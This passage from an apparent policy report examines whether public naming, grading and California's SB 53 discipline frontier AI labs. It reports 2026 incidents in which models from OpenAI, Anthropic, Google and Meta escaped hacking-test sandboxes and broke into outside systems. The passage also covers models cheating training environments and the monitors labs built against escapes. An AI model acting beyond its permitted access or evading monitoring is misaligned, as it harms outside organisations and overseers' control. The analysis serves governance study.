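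The panel did little to penalize Anthropic's retreat in its grades. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's overall score fell by 0.01, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. Meta's grade in that domain also rose, OpenAI's stayed the same, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C. The panel still considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed, and evidently gave that more weight than the lost pledge. The written comments were much harsher. One reviewer said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

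If that reviewer is right, publicity has had the opposite of the effect Johnson found at firms near those OSHA named. An AI company whose rules depend on its rivals' conduct can use news that a rival has loosened its rules as a reason to loosen its own.

### Why the grades cannot show cause

The Index's indicators and review panels have changed between editions, so scores could change even if the companies did not. The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), used 42 indicators, and later ones used 33, 35 and 37. The panels had seven, six, eight and seven members, and only David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell served on all four.

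Replacing one reviewer can change a company's score. Suppose four reviewers grade a domain, and a new reviewer who gives a company a D replaces one who would have given it a C. The domain average falls by 0.25 and the overall score by 0.25 ÷ 6 = 0.04. OpenAI's score fell by less than that between the last two editions. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then more than halved in the next seven, though the company never published a framework or answered the questionnaire in that time. These swings probably reflect changes in the graders more than changes at DeepSeek.

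New laws also arrived while the institute was grading companies. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and AI companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give theirs to the EU's AI Office. The July 2026 report links the fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU. But SB 53 may have weakened the promises in those frameworks. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will".

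The biggest obstacle to measuring the grades' effect is the lack of a comparison group. The Index grades nearly all the frontier companies on the same day, so researchers have few, if any, ungraded frontier labs to compare with the graded ones, and cannot separate a company's response to its own grade from its response to a rival's.

Many of the companies that made the Seoul promises were not in the Index's first edition, which allows a crude comparison between graded and ungraded companies. Stelling and her co-authors cover 18 companies that made the promises. Five of the six that received grades in December 2024 have published frameworks, compared with seven of the other twelve. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the first grades came out. Excluding them, two of the three graded companies (Meta and xAI, but not Zhipu AI) published a framework, or 67%,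 compared with 58% of the ungraded companies. If either Meta or xAI had not published, the ungraded companies would have had the higher rate.

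## California's frontier AI law and the accusations against OpenAI

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that ignores its framework now risks a fine as well as a bad grade, and critics can accuse it of breaking the law as well as its word. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of violating the law in February 2026 and again in September.

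### What companies must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier" developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the bill's duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must each publish a framework describing how they set danger thresholds, what they do when a model reaches one, how they use outside evaluators, and how they manage the risks of using their own models internally.

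Legislators let companies decide what their frameworks contain, so a company can comply by publishing weak thresholds and meeting them. It can also change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This publication requirement addresses one complaint by Stelling and colleagues, who found that outsiders cannot easily tell sensible adaptation from weakening without a log of changes. But the company still decides what counts as a good reason for a change.

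A large developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially changed model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A system card, the safety report that labs already issue with new models, can serve as the transparency report. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of information removed and keep the full text for five years.

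Finally, a company may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. These are disclosure rules of the kind Brandeis wanted for bankers.

### What the state keeps confidential

Companies report accidents to the state rather than the public. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All these documents are exempt from the state's public records law. Legislators reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

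From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report on incidents, with "anonymized and aggregated" information. The attorney general must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. Because there are so few large developers, an anonymous count of incidents could lower the public's opinion of all of them, as news of the FCA's review did with British life insurers. But it would give no lab a reason to have fewer incidents than its rivals.

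Many alarming events will not appear in the count. The theft of a model's weights, or the loss of control over a model, qualifies only if someone is hurt or killed, or if the harm is catastrophic. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, but not if this happens in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It had no duty to report the intrusion because of these limits, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. State officials agreed that the intrusion fell below the threshold, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

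Employees are the other possible source of information. The law bars companies from punishing staff who go to the attorney general or a federal authority with evidence of a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. This new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, although older California law protects others who report violations. By contrast, any worker can complain to OSHA about a hazard such as a missing guardrail.

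### When an official can name a violator

SB 53 does not require officials to name a company that breaks it. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and he must sue to do so, so he would most naturally name a company when he files a case. The law does not stop him from speaking earlier, but his office has not always done so. In February 2026 it would not confirm or deny an investigation into the first Midas accusation. In August it announced an investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion and publicised a subpoena to OpenAI in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The FCA also decides case by case whether to name a regulated firm early, but it has a published test for doing so.

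Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November and announced the suit in a press release titled *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The cover of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. One of the policies allegedly broken called for the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The suit grew out of the intrusion, not what the Midas Project had said.

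SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, puts OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion and Anthropic's yearly revenue at nearly $20 billion. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

The law therefore depends on reputation. In the compliance formula, a company follows its framework only if C < p(F + R), which means that the reputational penalty has to satisfy

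R > C/p − F

Suppose a promised safeguard would delay a launch and cost the company $50 million. If the attorney general were certain to act, the reputational loss, R, would have to exceed $49 million to deter the company from skipping the safeguard. If he acted in one case out of ten, R would have to exceed $499 million. Doubling the maximum fine would barely change either figure.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

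OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which rates models' dangerous abilities. In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the company wrote that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level, but was activating the associated safeguards.

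The Midas Project replied that one set of safeguards was missing. OpenAI's framework called for protections against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and the group found no sign that the company had put them in place before the release. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the accusation and OpenAI's response.

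OpenAI said the extra protections were needed only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had explained the intended meaning in the system card. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

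The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing long tasks alone, so the company could hardly be sure that the new one lacked autonomy. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have rewritten it before the launch. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear. So did two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, according to Gallagher. She adds that OpenAI conceded, deep in the system card, that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

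OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out. If it had applied the same standard to autonomy, which it admitted it couldn't measure well, the safeguards would have been required even on its own reading.

A company has a motive to resolve such doubts in its own favour. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote that its original version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. The pressure would be greater at a lab that also feared a lawsuit, so making frameworks binding may make labs less candid in their ratings.

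No one was responsible for settling the argument. The attorney general's office told Fortune, which published Nolan's article, that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not discuss possible investigations. Fortune changed its headline the same day to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim. An employer named by OSHA can also complain to the press, but it is disputing a government finding, whereas OpenAI was disputing a small nonprofit's interpretation of a sentence OpenAI had written.

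### A second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI kept using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to severe risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

OpenAI's new framework covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It describes three risk tiers for each area except manipulation, where its approach is still "exploratory". The tiers for loss of control range from a model that deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests to one that tries to evade control in ways nobody can reliably detect.

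The February accusation could not arise under the new framework, because it depended on a specific safeguard that a High rating was supposed to trigger. The new framework ties no particular safeguard to any tier. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and says it will not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Fortune later reported that each tier comes with its own set of promised safeguards, but the text does not support this.

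The Midas Project's accusation may have pushed OpenAI into making vaguer promises. The timing fits, but there are other explanations. The document also serves as the public summary that OpenAI owes under the EU's code of practice, and Anthropic had made a similar split before the accusation against OpenAI. In December 2025 it published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher calls the compliance framework significantly thinner and says an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with. She works for an interested party, but companies do have an incentive to make commitments they can easily keep, which is also why their lawyers prefer "may" to "will".

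A company that falsely claims to follow one of the voluntary documents could still break SB 53's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. California's November lawsuit uses unfair-competition law in much the same way.

### Releases without risk tiers

The second accusation came in September 2026, when the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards mentioned the risk tiers in the new framework's four categories.

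OpenAI had rated the models under the Preparedness Framework instead, and given Astra the highest rating, "Critical", for hacking. The company told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and the newer document explained how its practices lined up with particular regulations. As in February, it said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53.

The strength of the accusation depends on what OpenAI promised. In its framework, the company promised to estimate risks using the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which gives it some room to leave them out. Elsewhere in the framework, it says without that qualification that it reviews the tiers in every category before accepting the remaining risk. OpenAI could have done this privately, so the Midas Project can show that it published no tiers, but not that it never assigned any.

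The missing assessment of loss of control is a stronger point against OpenAI than the missing labels. OpenAI says in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk, and SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the assessments it makes under the framework. Its Preparedness ratings are only a partial substitute because they cover whether a model could speed up AI research, which is one route to losing control. The Midas Project says the ratings include no assessment of loss of control as such. OpenAI could answer that it had labelled its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, apart from self-improvement. A court might accept that as a reason for publishing rough results, but it is a weaker reason for publishing none.

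The attorney general does not appear to have commented on this accusation. His office announced the OpenAI subpoena about two weeks later and said in the same release that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law, but the subpoena concerned the incidents involving OpenAI's models. By early December 2026, no official seems to have ruled on either accusation, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced any change to its reports because of them.

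### What a private accusation can achieve

An accusation from a private group could work in the same ways as an OSHA press release, by damaging the company's reputation or making a regulator more likely to act. The results of the two Midas cases are discouraging on both counts.

Customers would find it hard to judge either dispute. For the February one, they would have to decide whether a safeguard depended on one condition or two. The September one was easier to check, since a reporter could see that the tiers were missing from three system cards, but customers could not conclude from a missing tier that the product was dangerous. Customers who did care would also have had trouble finding a lab with a clean record. Gallagher says that Google released an updated version of its Gemini 3 Deep Think mode in February 2026 while pointing to safety tests of an older model, Gemini 3 Pro. The update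 scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and Google promises in its framework to run new tests after a material increase in performance. Google answered that additional evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

Gallagher's clearest example is xAI, whose framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. In August 2025, a week after publishing that rule, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the Midas Project could only call the release a broken promise. Had the release come in 2026, the accusation would have rested on a numerical limit and been far harder to dispute than either of those against OpenAI.

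The group also has little power to start an official case. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which isn't required to review the report. A missing safeguard or a missing tier is not such an incident, and private groups cannot sue for the penalty. The volunteers who posted about Chinese polluters had no legal power either, but they could point to an hourly reading above a legal limit, and the official they tagged could send an inspector that week. In California, the attorney general would have to prove in court what OpenAI's own wording required.

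After the first accusation, OpenAI did not become more careful in any way that outsiders could see, and seven months later it gave the same group grounds for a second. This is weak evidence that naming by a private group doesn't deter, because the second dispute concerned a different document and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if the Midas Project had kept quiet. OpenAI did change its position on the law. It had opposed SB 53 before it passed, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). However, the request followed the Hugging Face intrusion and dealt with models that bypass other companies' security, not with missing safeguards or risk tiers.

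An independent check would make accusations harder to dismiss. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a 2025 California Assembly committee analysis. Legislators removed the audit requirement before the bill passed. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, calls the law's approach "trust but verify". Its November 2026 report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), argues that California still has to strengthen its means of evaluating AI systems and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. SB 53 relies a good deal on companies being honest, and the only official who can punish a false claim has to learn of it first.

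Audits would not be enough if the frameworks stayed vague. Gallagher would like an independent body to write the standards, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American company accounts. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, argued that the law's flexibility is a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to fix the right standards. That objection may not apply to a standards body, which could revise its rules more often than a legislature can. Breaches of its rules would also be easier to identify than breaches of a vague requirement such as "appropriate".

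### New York, Illinois and the European Union

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie report. New York's RAISE Act also requires companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a watchdog there could likewise accuse a company of breaking its published promises, but would have the same trouble if those promises were vague. Illinois has gone further by requiring audits. Terms.Law (2026) reports that Anthropic backed both laws, as well as a Massachusetts proposal that would make leading companies hire independent evaluators of catastrophic risk and let the attorney general enforce the law.

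An auditor could confirm a breach that a group like the Midas Project can only allege. Whether that deters labs depends partly on whether the public learns what the auditor found. PCAOB inspectors had full access to large accounting firms, but the firms' clients learned of some of the inspectors' criticisms only years later, or never.

The EU relies more on fines. The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models were due to begin in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times the most that California can seek for one violation. In the example above, a fine of that size would justify the $50 million safeguard even if the chance of enforcement were one in ten and the fine never became public. The Commission publishes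 a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk, but being on the list is not an accusation. A fine would probably become public, though perhaps not soon, because even the FCA's quick cases took more than a year.

European officials also see more than the public does, because a company that signs the code of practice may publish only a summary of the framework it gives them. OpenAI promises that if it finds it has not followed its framework under the code, it will draw up and carry out a plan to correct this. It makes no such promise about California's SB 53.

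The state laws may not last. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress took that advice, the Midas Project could still accuse a lab of breaking its safety framework, but only as a broken promise and not as a violation of state law.

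## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the disclosures that followed

The Midas Project's accusations depended on the wording of OpenAI's documents, but OpenAI's failure in July 2026 was easy to understand. While the company was testing its models' hacking ability, the models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google each admitted that their own models had also broken into outsiders' systems.

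This episode is the nearest thing to a test of general deterrence among frontier labs, because one lab's failure became public and outsiders could watch its rivals respond. But the news came first from the victim and then from OpenAI. No regulator named OpenAI in July, so the episode did not begin with a publicity sanction in the strict sense.

### Who disclosed what first

Hugging Face gave the first public account on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It said that an autonomous AI agent had got into part of its systems, but not whose agent it was. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own models, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that they were responsible. SB 53 did not require a report, but staying silent would have been risky because the FBI already knew about the break-in, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging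 Face Breach* (2026).

Anthropic responded fastest. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's announcement led it to search 141,006 of its own test runs, starting on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. It published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

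All three incidents involved tests at Irregular, a security company that several labs use. Irregular had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who logs these incidents on his blog, OpenAI disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had attacked a real website because of a similar fault at Irregular.

Meta's case came out the same day, but through the press. Mann reported it for The Information from unnamed sources in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, and Meta then confirmed it to Fortune (2026). On NPR, Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*.

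Google waited longest to disclose its incidents. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the company confirmed three break-ins on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had found out about them. The break-ins had happened in May, again during Irregular's tests. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google had known since the end of July but saw no need to tell the public.

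By then outside researchers were finding incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed. One group reported that OpenAI's agents had exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis, and later that the agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May. The table combines Willison's log, the companies' own accounts, Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), and ABC News' update of that timeline under the same title (2026).

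| Lab and target | When it happened | When the public learned | Who published it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July | 16 July (OpenAI's role on 21 July) | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic: three organisations | from April | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic and OpenAI: targets of UK government tests | 25–28 July | 4 August | UK AI Security Institute |
| Meta: one company | unknown | 5 August | The Information |
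| OpenAI: RubyGems | May | mid-September | Outside researchers |
| Google: three companies | May | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal* |
| OpenAI: Australian health statistics site | 18 June | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia police site | 18 July | 9 October | Anthropic |

A lab published first in only two of these eight cases, both Anthropic's. OpenAI did volunteer some others, including its incident at Irregular and its agents' unexpected use of US government websites.

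### Investigations, a pause and a delayed model

Officials reacted quickly, though not all of their actions were responses to the intrusion. On 23 July two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on a government order. They cited Hugging Face as an example, but their draft is dated 13 July, three days before the first disclosure, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

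On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They told him to preserve records, protect whistleblowers and stop tests of this kind until the company could show it ran them safely. Three weeks later Alabama, one of the 15 states, announced a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

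In the meantime OpenAI had said it would slow the development of its models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 August, gave details. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. The same month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed.

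OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September despite the slowdown. More incidents then became public within a few days. On 24 September Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics site, and the next day OpenAI disclosed the activity on US government sites. OpenAI paused training on its most capable models on 26 September and delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September.

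The company and Anthropic were also reviewing their records. The two labs and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes in which models had behaved in troubling ways, according to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026). But some of the episodes came from tests in which staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour, many were failed attempts, and most had done no known harm.

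California's attorney general, who was already investigating the intrusion, announced a subpoena on 1 October. The Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly stepping up its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The state sued OpenAI on 16 November.

### Why the other labs acted

Ordinary learning best explains Anthropic's first steps. It stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement and before any reporter or official seems to have asked about them. The attorneys general did not write until four days after Anthropic published, and they wrote only to OpenAI. Anthropic learned from OpenAI's post that a test environment could fail in a way it had not checked for, so it checked. An anonymous report with the same detail would probably have had the same effect, so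 this is better evidence for sharing accident reports than for naming firms.

Fear of exposure may explain why Anthropic published what it found. By 27 July, Irregular and two of the affected organisations knew about the incidents. If each independently had a 20% chance of talking to a reporter, the chance that at least one would was 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Publishing first let Anthropic describe the incidents in its own words. It also listed how its case differed from OpenAI's, as a firm would if it feared that the damage to OpenAI's reputation would spread to it and hoped to gain at OpenAI's expense.

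Meta and Google ran the same risk and did not publish. Meta had probably known for little more than a week when The Information broke the story, so it may have been preparing an announcement. Google said nothing for about seven weeks, even though three rivals admitted to the same kind of incident in that time and reporters were clearly looking for more. According to Willison, Google's reason was that its model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. Fear of exposure therefore did not make Google disclose, though it could have made Google more careful in private.

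Tests by a shared vendor, Irregular, were behind incidents at four labs: Google and the three whose cases had come out by August. Anthropic told Irregular about the fault on 27 July, and Irregular says it notified the relevant labs in late July. Meta and Google may therefore have learned of the problem privately from Irregular, which would have told them whether or not Anthropic published anything. Much of the pattern of four labs reporting similar accidents within two months came from one company's mistake, though an observer might conclude that each disclosure had encouraged the next. A shared source of bad eggs distorted the results of the Los Angeles restaurant study in much the same way.

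Irregular had nothing to do with the Hugging Face intrusion, however, and without that intrusion Anthropic might not have searched its records in July. OpenAI's disclosure probably prompted the other disclosures, but partly through a supplier.

Pressure from officials came too late to explain the first disclosures, and it did not make the labs disclose everything afterwards. On 7 August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta to say by 7 September whether it had any earlier undisclosed incidents. Google, which did have such incidents, did not disclose them for another six weeks. Officials probably had more influence on OpenAI, which was preparing to go public and faced several investigations. It paused training the day after it disclosed its agents' activity on government websites.

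OpenAI said it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, its costliest decision that autumn, because its own researchers had voiced safety concerns. At Anthropic, many employees and some senior leaders signed a letter calling for the industry to coordinate the pace of development, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Johnson's results would lead us to expect such pressure from staff, since OSHA's press releases worked best where workers had bargaining power, and AI researchers have a great deal. But researchers can see their own lab's failures without reading about them. Publicity may have strengthened their argument, or they may have raised the same concerns without it.

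### More disclosure, and how much safer conduct

The labs disclosed more after July than before. OpenAI published a full technical report five weeks after its first announcement, and let two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate and publish their own findings. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that executives at other AI companies were demanding more detail, so some of the pressure came from peers. Anthropic went on to report much smaller incidents, including, in its October disclosure, a false tip about an unsolved murder that a Claude model had sent to a police website. The site had marked the tip as spam and never passed it on.

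The disclosures were still incomplete. The Office of Representative Casar (2026) replied to OpenAI that its answers were insufficient because the company had not released the logs of what its models did. Anthropic did not name the government website where its agents had filled in forms, and *The New York Times* learned from its sources that the site belonged to the State Department.

Publicity also prompted others to look for incidents. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites after the news about the wikis and found that OpenAI's agents had edited pages, tried to exploit a note-taking tool and sent heavy traffic. Transluce, a research lab, found attempted hacks on American and Canadian government sites, though it did not confidently attribute the Canadian ones to OpenAI. These searches resemble the tips OSHA received after its press releases, but they were done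 by possible victims and independent researchers, not the labs' employees. They raised the chance of getting caught for every lab, including those that had disclosed nothing.

Evidence of safer conduct is harder to find, because nearly all of it comes from the labs themselves. Anthropic reports the most specific changes:

- It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, then resumed them once the testers had agreed to new rules on isolation and monitoring.
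- It built a monitor that detects an attempt to leave a test environment, blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person.
- It paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they must pause the activity. The company admits that it already had such monitors but had not run them on the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. It calculates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Like the Chinese factories that only had to switch their equipment back on, OpenAI already had much of the fix and could apply it within weeks.

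Some of the changes had causes other than the intrusion. Anthropic had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April, after finding that models could cheat in some of them, and began a company-wide security drive the same month. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards partly because of what Astra could do. A simple comparison of the labs before and after July would overstate the effect of publicity, because some of the work was already under way.

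Even a specialist tester did not change course in time after OpenAI's announcement. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began a round of hacking tests four days later, on 25 July, and deliberately gave the models internet access. In 19 of 122 attempts, the models took unapproved actions on the live internet, some of them against real people.

The dates of the incidents are slightly encouraging. Every case in the table with a known date happened by 28 July, although reports kept appearing until October. September's bad news was therefore mostly about old events, just as extra inspections after an OSHA press release would turn up old hazards. But the absence of later incidents is weak evidence of safer conduct. Google's break-ins and the attack on RubyGems took about four months to become public, so incidents from September might not be public yet.

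### Publicity as advertisement

News that a model broke into a well-defended company might attract customers who want a powerful model, whereas a press release about a factory's missing guardrail can't make the factory's products more attractive. Willison links to a commentary by Martin Alderson, who asks in the title whether the Hugging Face intrusion was a runaway agent or "a very bad marketing stunt".

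OpenAI's first announcement shows why people wondered. It said the incident involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", cited British tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access, and ended the post with a grateful quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive. Willison joked that Google's model had "finally caught up" on "Felony Bench", as if break-ins were a benchmark.

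In the compliance formula, the reputational penalty R then has three parts: L, the loss of trust; D, the cost of investigations and delays that the publicity brings; and A, the gain from looking powerful. A lab takes a precaution when

C < p(F + L + D − A)

Suppose a precaution costs $20 million, the fine is $1 million, the loss of trust costs $100 million and looking powerful is worth $150 million. With no investigations or delays, an accident that becomes public leaves the lab 150 − 101 = $49 million better off, so it has no financial reason to take the precaution. If investigations and delays cost another $200 million, the accident leaves it $151 million worse off. Even with only a 20% chance of exposure, the expected loss is then about $30 million, which is more than the precaution costs.

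The figures are invented, but D was clearly not zero for OpenAI. It got a letter from 15 attorneys general, at least two subpoenas and a lawsuit. It wrote that its new controls had meant "significant cost and delays to frontier research", and it held back a finished model. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know how much any of this cost, or whether it gained or lost customers.

The other labs' behaviour is also hard to explain if advertising was the main motive. Meta and Google probably wouldn't have kept quiet if hacks were good publicity, although their models' methods were too basic to impress many customers. Anthropic's models also used basic methods, but it published anyway and stressed that they had exploited no complex weakness. Advertising explains OpenAI's tone in July better than it explains the labs' decisions about whether to disclose.

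The attorneys general based much of their letter on OpenAI's own post, quoting it in several demands for records. OpenAI had the worst incident, so it would probably have faced the most investigations however the news came out. But a lawyer at another lab who reads the letter will see that a detailed admission helps investigators.

### Coverage and company action through November

Coverage continued past the first few weeks, when it usually fades after an OSHA release, because researchers, reporters and the labs kept releasing new information. The Associated Press published its timeline at the end of September and had to extend it on 10 October. Willison wrote 20 posts about such incidents between July and 10 October, but seems to have written none in the following six weeks.

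The lawsuit returned the incident to the news. On 16 November, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reported the state's claim that poor security had made the attack "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) covered the suit for technology readers, and CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) covered it for Californians. An official case can evidently revive attention four months after an incident, which a voluntary post can't do once its facts are known. It can also prolong the reputational penalty for as long as the case lasts.

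It is much less clear whether the labs' precautions lasted as long. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed its hacking tests and most of its training, and OpenAI was slowly restarting some work even before its second pause. Both had described the pauses as time to install safeguards, so restarting is no sign that standards slipped. It matters more whether the monitors stay on and the outside testers keep to Anthropic's rules. In early October, OpenAI's strategy chief told an Australian parliamentary hearing that staff could now step in at once if a model in training went online without permission. No outsider seems to have checked that claim, or Anthropic's rules, since.

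## Comparing the cases: could naming discipline a handful of AI labs?

The table compares OSHA's press releases with nine other cases in which someone named, graded or fined firms, or exposed what they had done.

| Case | Who named the firm | What backed the naming | Who could react | Measured effect | How long it lasted | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA press releases | Regulator | Inspection and fine | Workers, customers, nearby employers | 73% fewer violations at peers | At least three years | About 20 later inspections per group |
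| Chinese polluters | Volunteers | Sensor readings above a legal limit | Local regulators | 62% fewer violations at named plants | Until the eight-month trial ended | Thousands, with no clear spillover |
| Clean Air Act watch list | Regulator | Record of violations | Neighbours, state officials | Chance of a violation at listed plants down 15 to 23 points | Unknown | Not studied |
| Water polluters | Regulator | Fine | Other mills | Two-thirds fewer violations statewide | Measured for one year | Up to a few dozen |
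| Los Angeles restaurants | County inspectors | Hygiene score | Diners | Higher scores, no proven fall in illness | Unknown | Over 20,000 |
| British financial firms | Regulator | Finding and fine | Investors, customers | Loss of 1.41% of market value beyond the payments | Not measured | Not studied |
| Big Four auditors | Regulator | Disciplinary order | Clients, investors | Lost clients, no clear gain in audit quality | Clients stopped reacting to later censures | Three |
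| Nuclear plants | Industry institute, in private | Visits by experts | Other chief executives, an insurer | Impossible to separate from regulation | Unknown | All other US operators |
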